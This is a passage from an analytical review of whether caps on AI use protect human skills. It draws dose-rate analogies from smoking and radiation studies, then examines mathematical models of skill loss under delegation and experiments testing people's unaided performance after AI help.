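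Data on real smokers support both points. Rusmaully, Tvardik and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of lung cancer among women in relation to lifetime history*, compared 716 women around Paris who had lung cancer with 757 who did not. Among women who had smoked for at least 40 years, the odds of lung cancer were 2.5 times those of the lightest, briefest smokers for women who smoked fewer than 10 cigarettes a day, 10 times for those who smoked 10 to 19, and 19 times for those who smoked 20 or more. Among women who smoked 20 or more a day for less than 20 years, the odds were only 1.7 times as high, and the margin of error included no difference. The women chose how much to smoke and reported it from memory, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the pattern is very strong.

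The benefit of cutting down probably depends on the starting point. *Risk of lung cancer in relation to various metrics of smoking history* (Remen, Pintos and colleagues, 2018) found that years of smoking predicted lung cancer better than cigarettes per day did in Montreal. Men who smoked more than 20 and up to 30 cigarettes a day had 9.5 times non-smokers' odds of lung cancer, as did men who smoked more than 30 and up to 40. Cutting down from 40 to 25 a day would therefore seem to do little, while cutting down from 25 to 10 might do a lot. A cap on AI use that affects only the very heaviest users could likewise do little to reduce harm.

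A harm can also appear to shrink when only the comparison group has changed. In Peto's model, a pack-a-day smoker who started at 15 has about 12 times a non-smoker's rate of lung cancer at age 40. If he quits then and his rate stays flat, he has about five times a non-smoker's rate at 50, because the non-smoker's rate has risen with age. If a study found former AI users catching up with non-users, researchers would need to check which group had changed.

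### Radiation received in seconds or over decades

The survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki received nearly all of their radiation within seconds, while workers in nuclear plants receive theirs in small amounts over many years. Researchers measure both in gray, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue, and compare the extra cancer per gray. The *dose-rate effectiveness factor* is the survivors' figure divided by the workers' figure. If it is 2, a dose received slowly causes half as much cancer as the same dose received at once, and if it is 1, the rate makes no difference.

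Lowe, Roy and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence in *Radiation dose rate effects* and put the factor for cancer in people between 1 and 3. Two large groups of workers account for much of that range. One is the group of about 308,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States covered by the INWORKS study, and the other worked at Mayak, a nuclear complex in Russia. The table gives the increase in the death rate from solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood) per gray of exposure, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

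| Workers | Increase per gray among workers | Increase per gray among comparable bomb survivors | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| INWORKS | 29% (3 to 58) | 28% (16 to 40) | About 1 |
| Mayak | 16% (7 to 26) | 46% (18 to 85) | About 3 |

Spreading a radiation dose over a career prevents about two-thirds of the cancer it would otherwise cause if the Mayak result is right, but none of it if the INWORKS result is right.

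The studies may disagree less than the table suggests. The wide INWORKS interval contains the whole Mayak interval. The survivors' figures also differ because the researchers chose different survivors and cancers for each comparison. For Mayak, they left out cancers of the lung, liver and bone, which plutonium might have caused in the workers. But longer follow-up of the INWORKS workers has since raised their figure to about 52 percent per gray, which makes it look less likely that slow exposure reduced the harm in that group.

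Differences in background cancer rates could also produce a false dose-rate effect. Suppose a gray of radiation adds the same number of cancers in two countries, but one has twice as much cancer to begin with. The percentage increase there will be half as large, even if everyone received the radiation at the same rate. For this reason, Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on percentages alone.

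Careful matching removes only some of these problems. In *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure*, Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues (2021) made the INWORKS comparison by restricting the ages at exposure, leaving out the first five years of follow-up and weighting the survivors' results to match a workforce that was 88 percent male. The survivors still had an average dose of 116 thousandths of a gray, against 19 for the workers. A study of AI users would have the same difficulty, because people who use a chatbot lightly every day and people who use it in bursts will probably also differ in their total use.

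More recent work has narrowed the range of the factor without settling on a value. A task group of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations shape safety rules in many countries, has reviewed the evidence again. *Major Conclusions*, by the group's chair, Rühm (2025), summarises the draft report, which puts the factor at about 4 or less in cells, between 1 and 2 in animals, and between about 1 and 3 in people. The group considers values far above 3 or below 1 unlikely. The report was final by April 2026 and due for publication that year (ICRP, 2026). *Breast cancer incidence and mortality in population studies of radiation exposure* (2026) pools studies of women published between 2005 and 2022. Its main result, as reported in the Institut national du cancer's research bulletin *Etiologie* (2026), was that the extra risk was higher after exposure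 at high rates. The extra risk was also higher after doses of 1 to 5 gray, so some of the apparent effect of rate may come from the size of the dose.

The ICRP group separates the effect of dose size from the effect of dose rate. Among the bomb survivors, who all received their doses at once, the risk of dying of solid cancer *per gray* is about twice as high at 1 gray as at a hundredth of a gray. A small dose can therefore do less damage per gray than a large one even when both are received at once. Similarly, if light users of AI lost less skill per task than heavy users, it could be because slower use gave them time to recover, or because the first few hundred tasks do little harm at any speed.

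The effect of dose rate also varies among outcomes other than cancer. Lowe and colleagues report that animals given a dose slowly generally lived longer than animals given the same dose quickly, but that for cataracts, slow exposure seems to do more damage. They found too little evidence to judge how rate affects other diseases in people.

Regulators have had to set limits without waiting for agreement on any of this, and they can base different rules on the same science. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. But Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the commission proposes to drop the requirement to keep exposures as far below the legal limits as reasonably achievable.

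### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Recovery explains why the results differed between cats breathing cyanide and rats eating butter yellow. Researchers studying AI would have to measure recovery separately for each outcome. A doctor who stops using AI for a month might regain her speed at reading scans but not her ability to notice a rare tumour. Testing only her speed would then make caps look more effective than they are.

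The tobacco studies suggest recording the rate and duration of AI use separately. Someone who sends a chatbot 10 messages a day for four years and someone who sends 40 a day for one year have the same total dose, but if duration matters as much as it does for lung cancer, the four-year user is in far more danger. In that case, a school that delayed introducing AI by two years could protect its pupils more than one that introduced it immediately with a low daily limit. If pupils will use AI for the same number of years either way, a lower daily limit still helps.

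The timing of the test can also affect the result. Lowe and colleagues describe an experiment on chromosome damage in which cells received radiation slowly over a long period or in one burst. The slow and quick doses had different effects when the burst came at the start of the period, but not when it came at the end. A burst at the start leaves the cells more time to change before anyone examines them. Similarly, if one group of students does 500 assisted exercises in a month and another does them over a year, testing both at the end of the year gives the fast group eleven months to recover. Testing each group when it finishes removes that advantage, but the students are then different ages.

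The analogy is weakest when it comes to measuring exposure. There is no agreed unit for exposure to AI, and Šucha's framework does not include one. Radiation researchers had a similar problem because some kinds of radiation do more damage than others. When they calculate the survivors' doses, they count each unit of neutron radiation as ten units of gamma radiation. Nobody has worked out a similar conversion for different ways of using a chatbot. AI companies can log every message, whereas epidemiologists depend on smokers' memories. But each company's logs cover only its own products, which change from month to month, far faster than cigarettes did.

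People also change their exposure in response to its effects. Remen and colleagues ignored the last two years of each person's smoking, because early symptoms of lung cancer can lead people to smoke less. With AI, early harm could easily lead people to use it more. People who are losing a skill have more reason to give the work to AI, and their heavy use would then look like the cause of a decline that had already begun.

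The main difference is that people can learn from AI even when it might be harming them. Animals do adapt to some poisons, and Lowe and colleagues suggest that an adaptive response may explain why radiation shortens animals' lives less when it is delivered slowly. But exposure to chlorine doesn't improve a mouse's breathing. A radiologist who reads each scan before she looks at the AI's answer, and then studies the cases where they disagree, may gain skill with every scan, while a colleague who looks at the answer first may lose skill. Both have the same dose at the same rate, but a cap on assisted scans would protect him and deprive her of some of her training.

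## Mathematical models of skill loss under AI assistance

Capping AI use can give people more practice as well as reduce their exposure, whereas feeding a rat less of the poison butter yellow only reduces its exposure. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans a week, 90 of them with AI. A cap of 80 reduces her assisted scans by only a ninth, but it doubles the number she reads alone, from 10 to 20. The cap can therefore both slow her loss of skill and speed up her recovery, provided she reads the extra scans herself.

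Unlike Haber's rule, several models from 2026 include a term for practice. Their conclusions about usage caps differ, mostly because they use different assumptions about how people regain a skill and why they turn to AI.

### A model with a trap

*The enrichment paradox* follows two quantities. *H* is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks they hand to AI (no longer the dose, as in earlier formulas). Skill changes at the rate

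dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, and α sets its speed. People learn only from the share of tasks they still do, 1 − D. The factor 1 − H slows learning near mastery, and the factor H + ε slows it when people have little skill to build on. The constant ε, set at 0.01, stands for the training that lets someone start from nothing. The second part is forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks handed over.

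The share of tasks handed over changes too:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

Here *K* is the AI's ability, measured on the same scale as *H*. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ sets how strongly they respond) and when others are delegating (δ sets the strength of peer pressure). Delegation lowers skill, which widens the gap between *K* and *H* and leads to more delegation.

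When K is below 1, a population can settle into a state where people have full skill and delegate nothing, or one where they have no skill and delegate everything, depending on where they start. When K reaches 1, the skilled state stops being stable.

The often-quoted tipping point of about 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 workers with random noise added. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 for a K of 0.85, 0.16 for 0.90 and 0.05 for 0.95. According to the paper, noise causes workers to lose their skill before K reaches 1. Their initial skill probably matters too. The simulated workers begin at about 0.8, so an AI with K above 0.8 is better than they are from the start. In the paper's supplement, a population that starts at 0.95 and delegates almost nothing keeps nearly all of its skill for every K below 1.

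*The enrichment paradox* estimates K for real systems by dividing their scores on four professional and academic tests by experts' scores. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. If that measure is even roughly right, K is already past the tipping point, and only D can still be controlled.

### What a cap does inside the trap

The paper simulates a rule that makes people do a fixed share of tasks without AI. With K at 0.9, final skill is 0.16 without the rule, 0.31 with 20 percent mandatory practice and 0.53 with 40 percent. In this simulation, the 20 percent rule nearly doubles a very low figure but does not preserve the majority of human capability, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction. Random outages have a similar effect. When the AI fails a quarter of the time, skill ends at 0.35 instead of 0.13.

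The equation for skill also shows what happens if a cap holds D at a fixed level for good. With the simulation's learning and forgetting rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03), skill settles at these levels:

| Share of tasks done with AI | Long-run skill |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | Under 1 percent |
| 60 percent | 15 percent |
| 40 percent | 61 percent |
| 20 percent | 85 percent |

The simulated 20 percent rule did better than the top row, probably because in the simulation the AI can do only 70 percent of the work. An 80 percent ceiling then covers about 56 percent of all tasks, and at that level the equation gives a skill of 26 percent.

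In each row, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. A cap that stays in force therefore gets people out of the trap if it is strict enough, while a lenient one has almost no long-run effect. The threshold between the two is D = α/(α + β), which is 62.5 percent here. It would be about 76 percent with the rates that the paper fits to school test scores. The right figure for radiologists is unknown.

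Solving the equation in *The enrichment paradox* shows that recovery from zero to half of full skill, with all AI removed, takes about 92 time steps. Another part of the paper reports 78. The paper also gives a figure of roughly 2,000 steps, and suggests that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover, but that figure ignores the way learning speeds up as skill returns. Losing the first half of one's skill under full delegation takes 23 steps, so relearning is about four times slower, but the loss is far from irreversible. If ε is 0.25, the value the paper associates with what individuals retain, recovery takes 28 steps. The most pessimistic case applies to institutions that have lost their teachers and training programmes.

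The paper adds a second skill to the model to test the possible objection that time saved by AI goes into other skills. In this version, total skill rises modestly while the AI is good at only one of the two skills, but both skills collapse once the AI is good at both.

### What the fitted numbers can support

The forgetting rates come from four studies of students, endoscopists, GPS users and airline pilots. For each, the paper takes a single loss after a time *t* and calculates

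β = −ln(1 − loss)/t

A formula with one adjustable number can always be made to fit a single measurement perfectly, as the paper acknowledges. The formula also leaves out the AI's ability, peer pressure and relearning, so the fit can't show whether a trap exists.

Some of the losses are doubtful too. A failure rate doesn't measure how much ability each pilot lost, but the paper treats a 38 percent failure rate on a simulator task as a 38 percent loss of ability, because nearly all the pilots could once do the task. If 100 pilots had scores spread evenly from 70 to 83 on a test with a pass mark of 70, all of them would pass. If each then lost 5 points, about 38 would fail, although each would have lost only 6 or 7 percent of his score. The forgetting rate would then be about a seventh of the published one. A correlation doesn't give the size of a loss either, but the paper turns a correlation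 of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory into a loss of about 30 percent for GPS users.

A larger test uses 102 national maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use in place of D. The skill equation fits them well with only three parameters. But internet use isn't delegation to AI. Also, the average score in OECD countries fell by 28 points, 17 of them between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes the pandemic. The paper describes the tipping point as a "model-derived hypothesis".

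### Models in which skill can always return

In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model workers who move up or down between skill levels. A worker puts in just enough effort to reach the output that is worthwhile for her, so she puts in less when the assistant is more helpful. Effort makes her more likely to move up, and forgetting moves her down at a constant rate.

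The paper's Proposition 3.3 shows that, in the long run, the share of workers at or below any given skill rung is at least as large under more assistance as under less. Suppose there are only two rungs, unskilled and skilled, and each month 3 percent of unskilled workers become skilled while 1 percent of skilled workers slip back. Eventually three-quarters of workers are skilled. If a better assistant cuts the rate of learning to 1 percent a month, only half eventually are. The loss lasts as long as the extra assistance does, but skills recover if assistance falls, because a worker on the bottom rung always has some chance of climbing.

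"Assistance" here means how much the tool helps on each task, whereas a volume cap limits the number of tasks without weakening the tool. The result probably carries over to volume caps, since a task done without AI requires full effort, but Aouad and colleagues don't prove this. The proposition also assumes that the AI always works, that each extra unit of effort is equally burdensome, and that workers ignore their future skill. Most importantly, it assumes that AI help replaces effort, so the conclusion would reverse for a tutor that makes students try harder.

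The effect of a cap on output depends on how fast people forget. If a skill fades very slowly, nearly everyone reaches the highest skill level and more assistance only helps. If the skill fades fast and depends heavily on effort, more assistance can lower long-run output, so a cap could eventually make up for any output lost at first.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, also let skill return. When people work alone, their skill *s* moves towards 1 at the rate ε(1 − s). When they work with AI, it moves towards a floor η at the rate ε(η − s). (Their ε is the speed at which skill changes, and has nothing to do with the ε above.) A worker who alternates between the two ends up near

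s = 1 − (1 − η) × share of work done with AI

If the floor is 0.4, doing 80 percent of her work with AI leaves her at 0.52, and a cap of 40 percent leaves her at 0.76. Halving the share halves the loss, as in the simple recovery equation earlier.

### When other people's choices keep the harm going

Frigerio and colleagues assume that people compare earnings and tend to copy whoever earns more, and this imitation creates the trap in their model. As more people use AI, average skill falls, working alone pays less, and AI becomes more attractive. This effect is opposed by another: AI-assisted work loses value when everyone's output looks alike.

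When the fall in skill outweighs that cost, the population can again settle into either of two states. In a simplified version, where fully skilled work without AI has a value of 1, most people avoid AI until its benefit reaches about 0.93, then switch to it. They switch back only if the benefit falls to about 0.33. When the model tracks each person's own skill, the range where both states are possible can shrink to between 0.79 and 0.96, because people who still work alone stay more skilled than average and have less reason to switch.

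People who keep enough of their skill *while* using AI remove the trap altogether. It disappears, approximately, when

(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) ≤ c + 8m

where *c* is the cost of similar output, *m* is the rate at which people switch at random, and ρ compares how fast skill changes with how often people change their way of working. With the paper's main values (c = 0.25, m = 0.002), AI users would have to keep about 73 percent of full skill if they switch often (ρ near 0), or about 47 percent if ρ is 1. A better-designed assistant might achieve that without any limit on use.

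In this model, a temporary cap may also have a lasting effect. If the cap stays in place until most people have regained their skill and gone back to working alone, the population may stay in that state after the cap ends, provided the AI's benefit is still in the range where both states are stable. If the cap ends too soon, people drift back to relying on AI.

A cap's effect also depends on whom it applies to. Suppose the skill floor is zero. If everyone uses AI for 40 percent of their work, everyone's skill settles near 0.6. If 40 percent of people use AI for all their work and the rest never use it, the average is also 0.6, but those 40 percent have lost the skill completely.

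*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the loss across a whole community rather than in individuals. A doctor, for example, needs both general medical knowledge and facts about her patient. Working out a case teaches her about that patient and adds a little to what the profession knows. If AI gives her good advice about the patient, the effort is less worthwhile to her, so the profession learns less.

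The stock of shared knowledge *X* changes from one period to the next by the rule

next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + contribution))

where the contribution comes from everyone's effort, and Σ² is the rate at which old knowledge goes out of date. Suppose Σ² is 0.1, the stock is 5 and effort adds 5. The next stock is then 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5 again. If AI halves the effort, the next stock is 4.3. Facts about a patient are less useful to a doctor who knows less medicine, so people then put in even less effort, and the stock falls again.

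The stock doesn't have to fall to zero, because total collapse is a stable state only if effort responds very strongly to its reward. When effort is already low, doubling the reward would have to multiply effort by more than sixteen. People on fixed salaries are unlikely to respond that strongly. But where the condition holds, it holds even without AI, so once the stock has fallen far enough, even a complete ban on AI would not restore it.

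Acemoglu and colleagues study making AI advice less accurate as a remedy, but they don't model a cap on how much people use it. A cap should work in the same direction, since people would have to think harder about the cases they handle without AI. But it would have to apply to most of the community, because one doctor's effort hardly changes the shared stock of knowledge.

### When an employer would pay for practice

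An employer has its own reason to keep people in practice, which is that the AI sometimes fails. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, consider a firm whose AI outperforms its workers. Involving a worker more deeply lowers today's output but preserves the skill she will need when the AI is down. Her skill stays constant if her level of involvement, from 0 to 1, equals

γ/(φπ + γ)

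where π is the chance that the AI fails, φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of erosion. With values from one of the paper's illustrations (φ = 0.5, γ = 0.3), she needs an involvement of 57 percent if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, but 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. A reliable AI gives her hardly any practice at working alone. An employer that sets a limit now and never revises it may find that it stops protecting anyone as the AI improves.

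Below the maintenance level, more involvement delays the loss of skill but does not prevent it. Suppose a worker with a skill of 0.4 uses an AI with an ability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 45 percent. If we apply the paper's rule for skill over many periods, she loses all her skill in about 11 periods with no involvement and in about 79 with 50 percent involvement. At 60 percent, she slowly improves. The break is sharp because erosion in this model is proportional to the gap between the worker and the AI, so she loses skill faster as she falls further behind.

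The firm may well choose not to pay for practice. In the two-period version that Singh and colleagues solve, a firm whose workers can't leave aims for a target level of skill. It spends most on the least skilled workers, who have the most to gain and whose wages rise least as they improve. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the firm pays for no practice once it expects the AI to fail less than about 10 percent of the time. In the final period it never pays, since it has no later failures to prepare for.

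If workers can move between firms, the firms that help them build skills attract more applicants. This gives firms a reason to invest in their more skilled workers, whose wages rise more with extra skill. But when workers respond only weakly to such offers, firms invest less than they would if nobody could leave, because a trained worker may take her skill to a competitor. In both cases, the firm does not count the full value of her skill to her or to her next employer, so a voluntary limit on AI use could easily be too loose.

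### Which assumptions decide the effect of a cap

| Model | Effect of a lasting cap | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| *The enrichment paradox* | Large permanent benefit if strict, almost none if lenient | Learning requires existing skill |
| Aouad and colleagues | Smaller permanent loss, if the result extends to volume | AI help replaces effort, and a worker can always climb again |
| Frigerio and colleagues | Smaller permanent loss, in proportion to the cap | Practice restores a fixed fraction of the missing skill |
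| Singh and colleagues | Delay below the maintenance level, recovery above it | Erosion grows as the worker falls further behind the AI |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Can prevent collapse if early, may do nothing if late | Effort responds very strongly to its reward |

An experiment could distinguish between some of these assumptions. Suppose one group has fallen to 10 percent of full skill and another to 50 percent, and both stop using AI. The weaker group at first regains skill almost twice as fast as the other in the equation from Frigerio and colleagues, but less than half as fast in *The enrichment paradox*. Researchers would need to test both groups several times after they stop, since a single test would measure how much skill people had lost but not how quickly they were regaining it.

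## Experiments on what people can do after AI help is removed

A test without AI shows how well a person performs alone. It doesn't show how well she would have performed if she had never used AI, and any claim that AI has cost her some skill depends on that comparison. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the comparison a precise form, which they call the *skilling effect*. For the 50th case that a group of doctors decides, it is

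skilling effect = (average quality of case 50, decided alone after AI help on the first 49) − (average quality of case 50, decided alone after no AI help at all)

A negative result means the help has made the doctors worse at working alone, and a positive result means it has made them better.

Wang and Baiocchi take a negative skilling effect as a sign of deskilling, but the effect can also be negative for people who never had the skill. For example, if a student would have gone from 50 points to 80 by herself but reaches only 65 with AI, her skilling effect is −15, although she has lost no skill. Most of the experiments below involve people who were practising or learning, so they mainly measure this kind of shortfall.

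### Why testing before and after is not enough

A simpler method would be to test people before they start using AI and again afterwards. But scores change over time for other reasons. Wang and Baiocchi mention that decision-makers gain experience, the patients they see may change, and a shortage of resources may force different decisions. If a clinic starts getting harder cases in the same month it introduces AI, its doctors will seem to have lost skill.

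Comparing people's performance before and after AI help can also miss a harm, because people improve with practice. In a puzzle experiment described below, people who had cheap AI help improved by 1.32 correct placements a minute from start to finish, while people who had no AI improved by 1.95.

Random assignment keeps experience and harder cases from biasing the comparison, because they affect both groups alike. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have AI help, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. Results from people who stop just before case 50 give the first half of the formula, and results from those who have had no help so far give the second. Because others stop after 10 or 200 cases, the trial would also trace a dose-response curve. Those who stopped would keep working without AI, so their later cases could show how fast skill returns,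 although Wang and Baiocchi don't define a measure of recovery.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people change with repeated exposure to the tool. A common design switches the help on or off at random for each case, which makes the skilling effect hard to estimate because almost everyone has soon had some help. Wang and Baiocchi's mathematics covers tools that give a single recommendation and stay fixed during the trial, not chatbots, but the same comparison makes sense for a chatbot.

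The experiments below are simpler. Researchers give one group access to AI and withhold it from another, then test everyone without it. People with access can choose not to use it, so these experiments measure the effect of offering help rather than of using it.

### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, run online with 1,222 people in sessions of about 13 to 15 minutes. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and those in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skips or wrong answers.

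The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The table gives the results for the final three problems, with each difference in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI / without AI | Skipped, after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% (0.45) | 20% / 11% (0.27) |
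| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% / 77% (0.20) | 10% / 7% (0.10, could be chance) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% (0.42) | 8% / 1% (0.42) |

The first row probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with GPT-5 could solve that many without knowing any fractions. This removed about a quarter of the group without AI but only 3 percent of the AI group, which left more people who were weak at fractions in the AI group. In the second version, the researchers screened people with a short test before the AI was available. The exclusion rates were then nearly equal, and the gap in accuracy shrank from 17 points to 6.

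About half of each gap in accuracy comes from people skipping problems rather than getting them wrong. In the reading experiment, the AI group's solve rate was 13 points lower and its skip rate was 7 points higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that people might give up sooner because ordinary effort feels slow after getting answers in seconds, or because they haven't struggled through problems themselves and so don't know what they are capable of. Either could matter a great deal in a school. But an unwillingness to try might disappear sooner than an inability would, especially when people have something to gain from a correct answer.

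### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The differences were large:

| How people said they used the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
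| (Group without access) | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI, while people who asked for answers did 12 points worse. This could mean that the harm comes from getting answers, not hints.

The third row is a reason for caution. People who had access but didn't use it did 12 points better than the group without access, though their experience was much the same. The assistant can hardly have caused that difference. More likely, people who turn down help are better at fractions or more determined, and if so, people who ask for answers may be worse at fractions or less determined. Participants chose whether to ask for answers or hints, and only access to the AI was randomly assigned. All the groups scored similarly on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems, so it could have missed a difference between them.

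### Putting a price on each request

A price on requests is a soft volume cap, since people can ask as often as they like but have a reason to ask less. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested such a price with logic puzzles. Each puzzle showed six objects and gave five clues that fixed their order. People had two attempts, and after the first they learned how many objects were in the right place, but not which ones. They saw the solution at the end of each puzzle, and some objects carried marks that hinted at their position, so an attentive person could get better with practice.

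The 124 people in the final sample first did puzzles alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, 42 of them continued alone, 43 could ask for help but lost 0.1 points per request, and 39 could ask for help but lost 0.18 points per request. Each request revealed the correct place of one randomly chosen object. Finally, everyone worked alone again.

A solved puzzle earned one point, worth 15 cents during the middle phase. Five requests revealed the whole order, because only one place was then left. Together they cost 0.5 points at the lower price and 0.9 at the higher, so buying the entire answer was profitable in both groups, but at the higher price the profit was only 1.5 cents.

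Wu and colleagues assigned the prices at random, so differences between the three groups are evidence about what the price does:

| Group | Requests per person | Gain in correct placements per minute | Time per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| AI at 0.18 points | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| AI at 0.1 points | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

People asked for AI help half as often at the higher price, and they improved more, but the evidence for both differences is weak. The difference in requests, and the difference in gains between the cheap-AI and no-AI groups, are statistically significant only under a lenient test that looks for an effect in one direction and accepts a 10 percent risk of a false positive. The difference in time is much clearer. After cheap help, people took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who had no AI, while people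 who had paid the higher price were as fast as the no-AI group. Accuracy in the final phase was about the same in all three groups.

That last result differs from what Liu and colleagues found, possibly because Wu and colleagues paid people for each puzzle they solved in the final phase, whereas Liu and colleagues paid a fixed amount. People with a reason to keep trying may take longer instead of giving up. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

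Taken alone, the comparison of prices is mildly encouraging for caps, but it doesn't show why a higher price might help. People may have learned more because they asked less often, or because they thought longer before asking.

### Number of requests or time spent thinking

Wu and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by measuring *solo share*, the fraction of a person's time on each puzzle that passes before they first ask for help. If someone asks for help 60 seconds after starting a puzzle and finishes it 90 seconds after starting, their solo share is two-thirds. If they never ask, it is 1.

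The number of requests can be a poor guide to solo share. One person might ask for a single placement at the start of every puzzle and build the rest around it, which gives him a solo share near zero. Another might work alone for a minute and a half on each puzzle and then request three placements to finish it. She makes three times as many requests but does far more of the reasoning herself.

To compare the two measures, Wu and colleagues estimated each person's underlying ability before and after the AI phase from accuracy and speed together. They then modelled the change in ability as

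expected change = a + b × (ability at the start) + c × (solo share)

Wu and colleagues estimated *c* at 0.125 on their standardised scale, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.246. An extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5 percent higher accuracy and 2.5 percent faster solving at the end. When they replaced solo share with the number of requests, the coefficient was almost exactly zero, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.124. After adjusting for people's starting ability, they found that how often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved.

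This is the most direct evidence that how people use AI matters more than how much they use it, but it is weaker than it first appears. The interval for solo share barely excludes zero and overlaps with the interval for requests. Including solo share only slightly improved predictions for people left out of the fitting. A model without it already achieved most of the improvement over one that assumes everyone gains equally.

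Nobody assigned people a solo share either, and Wu and colleagues describe the link as an association. Someone who quickly works out what the marks mean will need less help for the rest of the phase, so her solo share will be high because she is learning fast. The model adjusts for her starting ability but not for how quickly she learns.

### When researchers choose the kind of help

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers assigned the kind of help people got. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. One group used a version of GPT-4 that would answer anything. Another used a version that acted as a tutor, with safeguards and guidance from teachers, and gave hints instead of full solutions. A third group practised without AI.

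The abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that during practice, students with unrestricted AI scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam without AI, the unrestricted group scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the tutor group's results were statistically the same as those of students without AI. Both AI groups used the same underlying model, so the difference between them came from the design of the help. A cap based on the number of sessions would have counted both versions as the same exposure.

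The tutor prevented the loss but produced no gain on the exam, despite the very large gain in practice. Practice scores are therefore a poor guide to what students have learned. Students with unrestricted AI also didn't notice that they had learned less.

In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people the same number of practice laps in a driving simulator. Each person drove two laps of a racetrack alone, two practice laps, and then two more laps alone. During the practice laps, ten people shared control with an AI that supplied 80 percent of the steering, throttle and braking, ten had an AI that guided them towards the parts of the track where they had most to learn, and ten drove alone.

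After the same number of assisted laps, people's unaided lap times improved about five times as much with the learning-oriented AI as with ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved most, but they had more than twice as many collisions during practice. A second experiment, with 30 people learning parallel parking, also favoured the learning-oriented AI, mainly when the car started from an unfamiliar angle. With only ten people in each group, the exact ratios are unreliable. The learning-oriented method also reduces the AI's share of control where people can learn most, so the two assisted groups had the same number of assisted laps but not the same help during them.

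The best-known experiment on programming is smaller. Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) studied 52 programmers learning a library, a package of ready-made code. As Wu and colleagues summarise it, AI help weakened people's understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, but some ways of using it that kept people thinking preserved what they learned. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only large effects. By contrast, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), by Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis of coding studies in which AI had no significant effect on learning.

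### Using AI less, or using it differently

Maier and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which comes closest to comparing the effect of how much people use AI with the effect of how they use it. They had 704 people in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-problem test alone. One group had no AI, and the other four had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only to people who explicitly asked for it.

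Two of those four groups received written feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding, but it didn't tell them to ask for less help. Everyone earned points with no cash value, normally 10 for each correct answer. Two groups, one of which also received the feedback, faced a penalty for relying on help. Their correct answers earned 10 points if they had used no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

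| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points penalty | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about 50 percent. Maier and colleagues registered both predictions in advance, and one-sided tests supported both. However, the usual two-sided intervals for both effects just include zero.

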